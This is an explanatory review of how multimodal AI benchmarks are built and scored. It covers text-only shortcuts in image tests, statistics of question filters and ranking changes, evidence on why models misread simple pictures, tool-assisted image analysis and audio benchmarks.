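Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe a way to find this flaw before a benchmark is released. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been tested. On CV-Bench, a test of simple visual skills, the model scored 47.3% before this training and 60.3% after it. Some of the patterns in the answers are easy to spot. For example, among the questions that ask which of two objects is closer, 64 mention books, and books are the right answer in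 60 of them.

On MMMU, the same training changed the score by less than a point. Yet GPT-4o scored 52.3% on its multiple-choice questions without the images, so it must have relied mostly on what it already knew. On CV-Bench, GPT-4o scored only 44.8% without images, barely above the chance level of 41.8%, so a tester who only withheld the images would have thought the benchmark was sound. But a model that had trained on similar questions could still exploit it.

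The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model scores without images. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three of the benchmarks without images, once without mentioning the missing picture and once telling the model that the picture was gone and asking for its best guess. The model did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues think that a model that answers as if there were a picture uses hidden patterns that it does not use when it is told to guess. The cause is uncertain, but developers who look for weak questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

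Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suspect that a model sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. They looked for a trace of this in two open models that did have the picture. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and grounded if the model admitted without the picture that it could not answer. They then paired each mirage-like answer with a grounded answer to a slightly reworded version of the same question. Given the difference between the model's internal activations for the two answers, a simple classifier could tell which was which in 96 to 97% of cases on VQA-RAD, a radiology test, and in 79 to 91% on MMMU-Pro.

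If they are right, rewriting the questions can fix only the first kind of mirage. But they present the distinction as a hypothesis, and their labels are uncertain. A model may give the same answer with and without a picture because the text suggests the right answer and the picture confirms it.

### What the ratio leaves out

Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and call the result the mirage score. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 47.9% of the MMMU-Pro questions (829 of 1,730) when it wasn't given the images and 76.0% when it was, so its mirage score is 0.63.

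Lucky guesses raise this ratio. Asadi and colleagues describe their MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, which is 0.33 of GPT-5.1's score with images. If we subtract chance from both of GPT-5.1's scores, its ratio falls to (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or 0.45. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, which consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. If a model scored 75% on it with images, random guessing without them would give a mirage score of 0.67. This may partly explain why the medical benchmarks look so bad.

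Even the corrected ratio does not show how often a model ignores the picture when it has one. A doctor may suspect pneumonia from a patient's history and still look at the X-ray. The difference between the two scores is easier to interpret. If pictures never make an answer worse, GPT-5.1 needed them for at least 28 of the 76 points it scored, and for the other 48 points we cannot tell. (Whether a model reads a picture correctly when it does use it is a separate problem.)

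The 76.0% is also in some doubt, because it may come from a harder version of the test than the score without images. Google DeepMind's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro lists MMMU-Pro scores of 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 68.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.0% for GPT-5.1. Asadi and colleagues give the same three numbers as their scores with images. They may have taken them from Google, which may have used the official version of the test, with ten options and screenshots. If so, the ratio is too high. GPT-4o scored about 13 points higher on the four-option version than on the official one.

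Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores probably come from different versions of the test. The model scored 68.0% on all 1,730 questions, or about 1,176 correct answers. Asadi and colleagues removed 1,302 questions that at least one model had answered without the picture, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2% on the remaining 428, or about 292 correct answers. If both scores came from the same version, it answered about 884 of the removed questions correctly with the pictures, or 67.9%, and it had already answered 858 of them without any. It is hard to believe that the pictures helped with only 26 more of those questions when the model got 68.2% of the supposedly harder ones right.

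### How many questions does luck delete?

Asadi and colleagues removed those 1,302 questions as part of a method they call B-Clean. They run each model once without images, delete every question that any of the models gets right, and then test the same models with images on the remaining questions. Using three models, they deleted 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM (a test of medical expertise), and 77.0% of MicroVQA (a test about microscope images).

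Many of the deleted questions may have been good ones. If models can only guess at a four-option question without its picture, each guesses wrong with a probability of 3/4, so the chance that three independent models all guess wrong is (3/4)³, or 42%. B-Clean would therefore delete 58% of such questions because at least one model guessed right by luck. With five options, as in the two medical tests, it would delete 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%.

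We can use this to estimate how many MMMU-Pro questions could be answered from the text alone. If that share is s and the models guess independently on the rest, then s + (1 − s) × 0.578 = 0.753, which gives s = 0.41. About 717 questions would then have been rightly deleted, and the other 585 would have been deleted because of lucky guesses. But models from different companies tend to favor the same options, so their guesses are not fully independent. If all three always made the same guess, lucky guesses would delete only 25% of the questions that the text didn't give away, and s would be 0.67. The true share is probably between 41% and 67%, which is still high for a benchmark whose developers had already filtered it.

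This estimate also depends on the number of options. On the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, where random choice scores 12.8%, three independent guessers would delete only 34% of the good questions.

Other filters are less affected by lucky guesses because they require several models to agree. The table shows how often each filter would delete a four-option question that needs its picture. These rates assume that the models guess independently and that each repeats its first guess if asked the same question again.

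| Filter | A question goes if | Deleted by luck |
|---|---|---|
| B-Clean | at least 1 of 3 models is right | 58% |
| MMStar | at least 3 of 8 models are right | 32% |
| MMGist | 5 models are right more than half the time on average | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | at least 3 of 4 models are usually right | 5% |

Yuan and colleagues built MMGist by filtering 18 older benchmarks. They had five small models from different companies answer each question eight times without its picture, which gave 40 answers per question. If all 40 were independent guesses, more than half would be right for only about one question in 6,000. The 10% in the table is for the opposite case, in which each model gives the same answer all eight times. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, so Yuan and colleagues raised the filtering threshold for them from 50% to 80%.

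This more cautious filter still removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total. Without images, the five models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D. They were among the smaller and cheaper models of 2026, yet they did better on MMMU than Gemini Pro had two years earlier. The prompts differ, so this comparison is rough, but Brown and colleagues found the same trend within one model family. On MMMU, the score without images rose with the size of the language model, and using the larger language model added more points than adding the images did.

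Deleting questions that models can answer from the text also makes a benchmark harder for reasons unrelated to vision, because those questions are often easy. Faulty questions, however, tend to remain. If the answer key is wrong, a model that reasons well will be marked wrong with or without the picture. Yuan and colleagues had people look for faulty questions and removed them, but B-Clean has no such step.

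GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA benchmark with images, but only 15.4% on the 240 questions that B-Clean left. The two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2% on those questions, and random guessing would score 20%. A model can score below chance because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model has already answered wrongly once, and if the image does not change its answer, it will be wrong again. These results suggest that the images helped little on the 240 questions, but we cannot tell whether this is because the models read microscope images badly or because the questions are unusually hard or faulty.

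One way to check a filter is to compare it with deleting the same number of questions at random. Brown and colleagues did this on MMMU. After they removed the 100 questions where training on the test's text helped most, the gap between an open model's scores with and without images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. The new gap is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points produced by 1,000 random deletions of the same size. Asadi and colleagues report no such comparison for B-Clean.

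### Did the filters change the ranking?

Asadi and colleagues report that B-Clean changed the ranking of the models on two of three benchmarks, which they take as a sign that shortcuts had distorted the original rankings. Yuan and colleagues found that MMGist preserved the ranking of 27 models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. Both findings can be true, though they seem to contradict each other.

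The correlation in question is Spearman's, which compares ranks. If model i moves by dᵢ places and there are n models, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared changes in rank in the ranking by Yuan and colleagues add up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300/19,656, or 0.985. In each of the two three-model rankings that changed under B-Clean, the second and third models swapped places, which gives ρ = 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Among 27 models, the same swap would leave ρ at 0.999. Quite a few neighbours in a ranking of that size can therefore swap places and still leave a correlation of 0.98.

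The range of the models also matters. The 27 models had scored between 39.7% and 77.3% on the full collection. No sensible filter would put a model with two billion parameters ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so much of the ranking was certain to stay the same. Asadi and colleagues compared three leading models, and some of their scores were very close. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were 0.4 points apart before the cleaning and 2 points apart after it, with their order reversed. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro is too large to be due to chance, but those scores may come from different versions of the test.

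Close competitors also swapped places in MMGist. GPT-5 was fifth on the full collection with 70.0%, just ahead of three models that all scored 69.6%. After the filtering it fell to eighth, 4.3 points behind the model in fifth place. With 7,262 questions and eight tries at each, that gap is too large to be luck. GPT-5 apparently got more of its original score from the removed questions than its close competitors did. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 18th to 22nd. So scores on the old benchmarks can separate a strong model from a weak one, but a buyer choosing between two leading models should not rely on them.

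### Two scores, and some private questions

The simplest remedy is to run every image test with and without the images and publish both scores alongside the chance level. Readers could then see how much of the score doesn't depend on the images. GPT-5.1, for example, scores 47.9% on the four-option MMMU-Pro without images, where chance is 25%. Asadi and colleagues recommend making this comparison a standard part of multimodal testing. Their results show that both runs have to use the same version of the test and the same prompt, apart from the missing images. Running each question several times would also help separate knowledge from luck.

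But testing a model without the images cannot detect every kind of contamination. If a model saw a test image alongside its answer during training, it could recognise the image and recall the answer. Without the image it would fail, as would a model that works out the answer from what the image shows.

Anthropic left out its MMMU-Pro results for Claude Mythos Preview because a large fraction of the benchmark's images were in the training data, mostly through textbooks and homework websites, according to *Section 6*, a summary of the model's April 2026 system card. Anthropic had searched that data for the test images and for distinctive answers, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the same summary. For CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific charts, Anthropic checked whether the contamination mattered by altering the questions or charts by hand while keeping the difficulty about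 the same. The model scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions, so memory had probably not helped it much. Anthropic found it too hard to make equally difficult variants of the MMMU-Pro questions.

Private questions, such as Google's MKA tasks, avoid most of this problem, but outsiders cannot check them. Yuan and colleagues could find the faulty questions only because the 18 benchmarks were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the questions and hold back the rest.

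While writing the questions for PoVisLE, a benchmark about Polish language and culture, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026, *Jako Tako or Fluent?*) regularly gave them to language models without the images and rewrote or removed those that the models could answer. They also gave models the image and the answer options without the question, and reviewed any question that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. The benchmark has 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. Nearly 30% of the images come from the annotators' own collections, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. For multiple-choice questions, a model has to pick the right answer in every rotation of the options, so blind guessing among four options succeeds about once in 256 tries. The team released 406 of the questions as examples and held back the other 1,960 for testing.

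## Why do models that pass expert image tests still misread simple pictures?

In mid-2024, GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about real charts. When researchers showed it two coloured lines and asked how many times the lines crossed, it was right only 41.6% of the time. The answer was always zero, one or two, so guessing would have scored 33.3%. The wording of the question gave no clue to the answer, so a model had to use the picture.

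### Crossing lines and overlapping circles

The line test belongs to BlindTest, a benchmark that Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vision language models are blind*. A program drew the pictures, so no model could have seen them in training. The scores are in per cent:

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 75.4 |
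| Decide whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 90.8 |
| Name the letter inside a red circle | 5.8 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0 | 41.3 | 20.3 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 77.7 |
| Count nested squares | 25.0 | 55.8 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 74.3 |
| Count the paths between two stations | 33.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
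| Average | 24.0 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 77.8 |

Gemini scored 20.3% at counting overlapping circles because it almost always answered "five". The pictures contained between five and nine circles, each number equally often, so a model that always answered "five" would score 20%. When Gemini miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because five overlapping circles look like the Olympic logo.

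The models did much better when the shapes were further apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted every set of circles correctly when they did not overlap, and it named the circled letter 95% of the time when the word had three extra spaces between its letters. The model could therefore interpret the questions correctly and count to nine.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%, which may be optimistic for some of the pictures. In the smallest ones, the circles can be 55 pixels wide with a gap of 5% of that width, which is less than three pixels. But such small details don't explain errors on pictures of six large circles on a white background.

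Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later model, averaged 72.8% on BlindTest, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version that reasons at length before answering averaged 71.6%, so the extra reasoning didn't raise the average.

*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used photographs as well as drawings. It turned 14 classic computer vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which people can answer at a glance. One task is to decide which of two marked points is closer to the camera, and another is to pick the piece that completes a picture. People averaged 95.7%, GPT-4 with vision 51.3% and Gemini 45.7%, while guessing would score about 38%. Specialised vision programs did much better than the language models, so the pictures contained enough information to answer the questions.

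Small models still did poorly on BLINK a year later. *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, scored 55.3% on the jigsaw task, where guessing between the two options would score 50%. On functional correspondence, which asks for the points on two objects that serve the same purpose, it scored 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

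### The same problem as text and as a picture

A wrong answer about a picture may also come from poor reasoning. To separate poor reasoning from misreading, *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents the same problem to models in several forms. The problems come from mathematics, science, algorithms and games. For example, a tester can show a network as a drawing or as a text list of its connections, then ask whether two points are connected. If a model solves the text version but not the drawing, it can evidently do the reasoning the problem requires.

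Models consistently did better with text. Across all the problems, Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 points lower with images, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 and Gemini Pro 14.9. These gaps don't measure vision alone, because a written list of connections tells the model that A connects to B, which it would have to work out from a drawing by following the line between them.

Later benchmarks tried to make the text and picture versions of a task more equal. *SEAM*, by Tang, Jiao and colleagues, used four fields that already have standard notations in both text and pictures, and again found that models often did worse with pictures. The 2026 paper *Same Content, Different Answers* tested 15 models on the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture of both. The models answered inconsistently across the three formats, some much more than others, even after the researchers allowed for errors in reading the text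 in the images.

### Simple pictures in late 2026

Su and colleagues at ByteDance and several Chinese universities released HumanSightBench in November 2026. It contains 2,876 questions that ordinary adults can answer by looking, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, or what text appears in a speech bubble. The answer to the second is the misspelled word "cirto".

Each question had to pass five checks:

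- The wording is clear.
- There is only one correct answer.
- The picture alone supports that answer.
- Three adults independently give it, within a limit of 60 seconds.
- A reader cannot work it out from the text alone.

After these checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three tries. It did well on recognising shapes (89.9%) and tracing lines (84.0%, though on only 25 questions), so some of the skills that BlindTest found weak in 2024 look much better. Counting is still very poor. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the 131 counting questions, and no other model did better. In an earlier round of tests, 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any of the eight models on any try.

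Some of these questions may be harder than the benchmark's rules intend. In one, the task is to count the rings that are the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To finish in 60 seconds, a person would have to find and count almost two rings per second. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three tries.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, focuses more on how reliable models are. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that test the same skill. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, and a variant asks for the colours of all the vowels in a different picture. Pictures accompany 316 of the prompts, and the other 228 are text only.

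The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But they answered all four prompts correctly four times each in only 85.8% of prompt families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable, at 92.4%.

The nine best models did worse with pictures, scoring 64 to 89% on the strict measure for families with pictures and 83 to 97% for text-only families. To find the causes, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers of all 18 models in the study. It attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, including 31% to a misjudged position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting. These labels are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to visual perception.

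### Five correct answers out of six

The gap between 97% and 85.8% follows from how the two scores treat a single mistake. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and estimated two chances for a set of four tries. The first, pass@4, is the chance that at least one of the four is correct. The second, pass^4, is the chance that all four are correct. If c of n tries were correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

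where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose a model counts the mugs in a picture correctly in five of six tries. Its single-try score on that prompt is 5/6, or 83%. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four of the six tries. Every set of four contains at least three correct answers, so pass@4 is 1. Only C(5, 4) = 5 of the 15 sets leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

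The score for a family multiplies the pass^4 scores of its four prompts:

| Correct tries on the four prompts | Single-try score | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83.3% | 1.2% |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0% | 0% |

The second row describes a model that can do the task but sometimes makes mistakes, while the last row describes one that fails on a particular picture no matter how many times it tries. Kelly and colleagues found that each kind of failure accounts for about half of the points that models lose on this measure.

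The strict score suits a company that processes thousands of delivery photographs without human review and needs the right answer every time. Someone who asks a chatbot about one photograph cares more about the single-try score.

### Are the models worse than people?

In 2024, there was strong evidence that models saw less well than people: people scored 95.7% on BLINK, and the best model scored 51.3%. The two benchmarks from 2026 support a more limited conclusion and don't prove that current models still see less well than people.

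Both contain questions that models had failed. For Humanity's First Exam, a seed question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and variants had to pass a similar test. Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models, but they do not report which models they used or how many questions they removed.

This kind of selection can create a gap in scores between a person and a model that are equally accurate overall. Suppose each answers 980 of 1,000 easy questions correctly, but they make their mistakes on different questions. A tester who keeps only the questions the person got right and the model got wrong ends up with a 20-question benchmark on which the person scores 100% and the model 0%.

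HumanSightBench comes closer to this extreme. All three reviewers had to answer every question correctly, so their score is 100% by design, and no new group of people took the finished test. If Su and colleagues removed nine out of ten valid questions because models could answer them all, GPT-6 Astra would have solved 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.656, or 96.6%, of the original collection. The share removed could be much smaller, and then its 65.6% score would be a better guide to how the model handles simple pictures in general.

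Prompt selection had a weaker effect on the scores in Humanity's First Exam because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the prompts. Newer models may still share weaknesses with older ones. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

Four people also tried each seed in this benchmark, using only pen and paper. On the 136 seeds in the final version, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the full set of prompts. The human figure is somewhat high because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least three of the four people had solved it. Before that filter, people scored 80.3%. They did not try the variants, but models scored about the same on the variants as on the seeds.

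Nobody measured how consistent individual people are over repeated tries. All four people solved 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 score of 95.6% on the seeds. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from four people trying once each and the second from one model trying four times. If a person had a 90.8% chance of success on each of 16 independent tries, the chance of getting all of them right would be 0.908¹⁶, or 21%. This estimate is probably too low, because mistakes tend to cluster on certain questions. The same calculation would give the five best models about 60%, but they scored 85.8%.

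Across all 315 candidate seeds, people did best on the vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). Models had the opposite order, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. People and models therefore fail on different questions, so a person who finds a picture easy can't assume that a model will read it correctly. The results don't establish that the best models make more mistakes than people on simple tasks overall.

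### Where does the information get lost?

A picture passes through an image encoder and a connecting network before the language model can use it. Researchers have proposed at least four causes for the errors on simple pictures, and the evidence for each is mixed.

The encoder may lose small details, since a three-pixel gap between two circles fills only a small part of a 16-pixel patch. But Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that models scored similarly on pictures of 384 and 1,155 pixels, even though the gap is three times as many pixels wide in the larger ones.

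They also tested directly whether the detail survives. They took the encoder's output in two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, and trained a simple classifier on it. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the output and picks an answer from that, so it can only use information that is already there. The results, in per cent, are for the encoder's output alone and for the complete model:

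| Model | Lines: encoder | Lines: complete model | Circles: encoder | Circles: complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 99.5 | 33.1 | 99.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 100.0 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 83.6 |

The information was also still there after the connecting network, so the language model received it and failed to use it. This is good evidence for clean drawings with two objects, but more information may be lost from a crowded photograph. The classifier also had an advantage because it trained on thousands of pictures of exactly the kind it was tested on.

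Another possible cause is the way encoders are trained. CLIP, the encoder in Phi-3.5, was trained to match pictures with their captions. A caption such as "a fox in the snow" rarely mentions which way the fox is looking, so this training does little to make the encoder represent that detail clearly. *VipAct* (2024) describes MMVP, a test of this weakness with 150 pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP represents as nearly the same. People scored 95.7% on its questions, and GPT-4 with vision and Gemini scored much lower.

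The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Ramachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and its competitors were notably better at tasks about what a picture contains than at tasks about its geometry. Captions mostly describe contents. *Pixels, Patterns, But No Poetry* tested models on artificial images that people read intuitively. Training the encoder on such images quickly improved the results, but training the language model on them did not help.

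This finding and the classifier's success with CLIP can both be true. For example, two pictures with the representations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, of 0.9998 out of 1. Yet a classifier that uses only the second number can tell them apart every time. An encoder trained on captions may keep a detail but represent it with such a small difference that the language model never learns to use it.

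Language habits can also override what is in the picture. All four models that Su and colleagues examined more closely read "cirto" as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on all three tries. The five-circle answers in BlindTest look like the same kind of mistake. But in Humanity's First Exam, only 8% of the wrong answers came from solving a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise, so habit cannot be the main cause there. *The Cost of Language* divides six BLINK tasks into those where text competes with the picture and those where the model needs the text. This division was made after the results were known, so the pattern still needs a fresh test.

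The fourth possible cause is that information passes poorly from the visual part of the model to the part that reasons. The LLaVA-OneVision models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters use the same visual encoder but averaged 18.8% and 45.9% on BlindTest. The larger language model evidently makes better use of the same visual information.

In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the image encoder's output and its connection to the language model separately. They gave four models blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures and trained a small network to restore the encoder's output. Restoring the output alone did not reliably improve the answers, but retraining the connection on the restored output improved them in 33 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were often small, and part of them came from the extra training itself. In one case,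 the score rose from 58.82 to 59.35 with extra training on undamaged pictures alone, and to 59.67 when the training also included damaged ones.

*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* goes further and argues that no linear transformation can align a model's representations of pictures with its representations of words. LLaVA's original connection, a single matrix, was such a transformation. The paper also conjectures that larger models will not solve this, because pictures and text contain different information. However, progress on tracing lines since 2024 shows that better models can fix at least some simple failures.

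More reasoning usually doesn't correct a model's mistakes in perceiving an image. Kelly and colleagues ran models at high and low reasoning effort. On the strict family measure, high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Object-counting scores rose by an average of 1.9 points across 18 models. A model that mistakes eight mugs for seven can reason at length and still be wrong. *BLINK-Twice* (2025) also found that models that reason in words still depend on what they first perceived.

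More reasoning has helped in some cases. It raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on vision from 35.9% to 55.7%, and Ramachandran and colleagues found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did better on geometry. The evidence as a whole suggests several causes. The poor link between vision and language has the best direct support for simple drawings, and lost detail probably matters more in crowded or finely detailed pictures.

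### Zooming, cropping and measuring

A model that can run code can enlarge part of a picture and process the enlarged version. This spreads the same detail over more of the encoder's patches, although it adds no information. A picture of 412 by 409 pixels fills about 660 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At four times the width and height, it fills about 10,500, if the model accepts an image that large.

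*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 161 tasks about images that biologists use at work, such as microscope pictures, maps of DNA rings and gels that separate proteins by size. The tasks need specialist knowledge, but across ten models working without tools, 83 to 93% of the errors came from misreading the image, which includes miscounting, picking the wrong value, overlooking something and misunderstanding the type of image.

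They then gave some of the same models code and let them inspect each image repeatedly:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tokens used, compared with no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

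The tools gave Claude Opus 5 better access to the image but no biology reference, so it must already have had much of the biological knowledge it needed. Besides vision and knowledge, the score with tools depends on whether the model can find the relevant part of the image, write working code and detect mistakes in its first reading. GLM-4.6V did worse with tools than without.

The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, compared with 40.4% in OpenCode, the open program used for the table.

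The human reviewers for HumanSightBench could zoom in on each picture, while the models received it once. This difference may explain part of the gap between people and models on that benchmark.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests newer models on the same 161 tasks, always with tools. It runs each task three times and gives credit only if all three answers are correct. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in November 2026 with credit for 103 tasks (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi scored only 45% because its answers varied more between runs.

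In the recorded runs, the models used the tools very differently. One task is to find protein spot 22 on a gel and estimate its weight from a scale at the side. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular weight). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the scale marks in pixels and calculated weights from them. It got 48.7 for the centre of the faint spot, but 53.0, which is outside the correct range, for the printed "22" beside it, only 13 pixels higher.

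Grok 4.7 opened 20 views of the gel, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50 to 70. It apparently measured from the label and its arrow instead of from the spot. Code can locate a point to within a pixel, but the model still has to recognise which point to measure from.

More inspection did not reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude used 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Lau and colleagues point out that drug researchers now produce such images for hundreds of thousands of chemical and genetic changes, so the price matters. At the average costs Artificial Analysis measured, 100,000 tasks would cost about $6,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $177,000 with Grok 4.7.

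## How do you test a model that listens and speaks?

The quickest way to test a voice model is to read an existing text benchmark aloud to it. OpenAI tested GPT-4o this way in 2024:

1. Take a question and its answer key from a text benchmark.
2. Have a synthetic voice read the question. OpenAI used Voice Engine, its own speech synthesiser.
3. Send the recording to GPT-4o, which answers in speech.
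4. Take the words of the spoken answer as text.
5. Score that text against the answer key, as in the original test.

This text-to-speech conversion gave OpenAI a large stock of audio tests at little cost, and it could compare the results with scores in text.

OpenAI also described the method's limits. Formulas and code are awkward to read aloud. For example, "a plus b over c" could mean (a + b)/c or a + b/c. OpenAI therefore avoided such questions or rewrote them first. If the synthetic voice garbles a word, the model may lose a point for the synthesiser's mistake. The recordings also lack background noise, people talking over each other and much of the variety in human intonation. A transcript doesn't preserve how the answer sounded, so a correct answer in a strange voice gets full marks.

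### GPT-4o's accent test

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o did worse with unfamiliar voices by comparing three of its own system voices with 27 English-language voices of men and women from many countries. Voice Engine converted the test questions to speech in all 30 voices. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), 12 MMLU subjects that use little notation, HellaSwag (common sense) and Lambada (continuing a text). GPT-4o scored marginally but not significantly lower with the 27 voices on all four benchmarks.

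This test would have detected a model that missed many words in most foreign accents. But a problem with one accent could easily go unnoticed, because the test compares averages. If GPT-4o had scored 20 points lower with one of the 27 voices and the same with the others, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.7 points. The voices also read written questions fluently, while real callers hesitate and correct themselves. And a model that misses one word of a trivia question can often still answer it, but a single misheard letter makes an email address wrong.

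### Questions about the sound itself

Recordings of real sounds let evaluators ask about things that no transcript contains, such as a barking dog, a trumpet solo, an angry tone or which of three people is speaking. Researchers released several such benchmarks in 2024. AIR-Bench and AudioBench cover speech, sounds and music, but mostly with basic tasks such as naming the emotion in a voice.

*MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to also require knowledge and reasoning. It has 10,000 multiple-choice questions about clips that last ten seconds on average. One question asks for a famous musician who plays the instrument in the background, with the options Yo-Yo Ma, Jimi Hendrix, Miles Davis and Flea. A model has to recognise the instrument and know who plays it.

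On a subset of 1,000 questions, people scored 82.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.9%, while guessing would score 26%. Sakshi and colleagues examined 500 of Gemini's answers and attributed 64% of the errors to misperceiving the audio and 11% to faulty reasoning.

Later models have come much closer to human scores on the same subset. *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026) lists 62.5% for GPT-4o's audio version and 71.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026), Foo, Yang and colleagues measured 77.4% for Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. They used a more forgiving scoring program because the official one marks correct but wordy answers as wrong. On 185 answers with unusual formats, the official program agreed with human graders only 26.0% of the time, while theirs agreed 97.2% of the time, so part of the progress may come from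 the scoring.

Newer benchmarks use longer recordings and separate the words from the sound. *MuLA-Bench* (2026) distinguishes questions whose evidence lies in the meaning of the recording from questions whose evidence is acoustic. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | All questions | Evidence in the meaning | Evidence in the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.4 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 72.1 | 26.6 |
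| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 60.9 | 66.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 24.9 | 29.1 | 11.6 |

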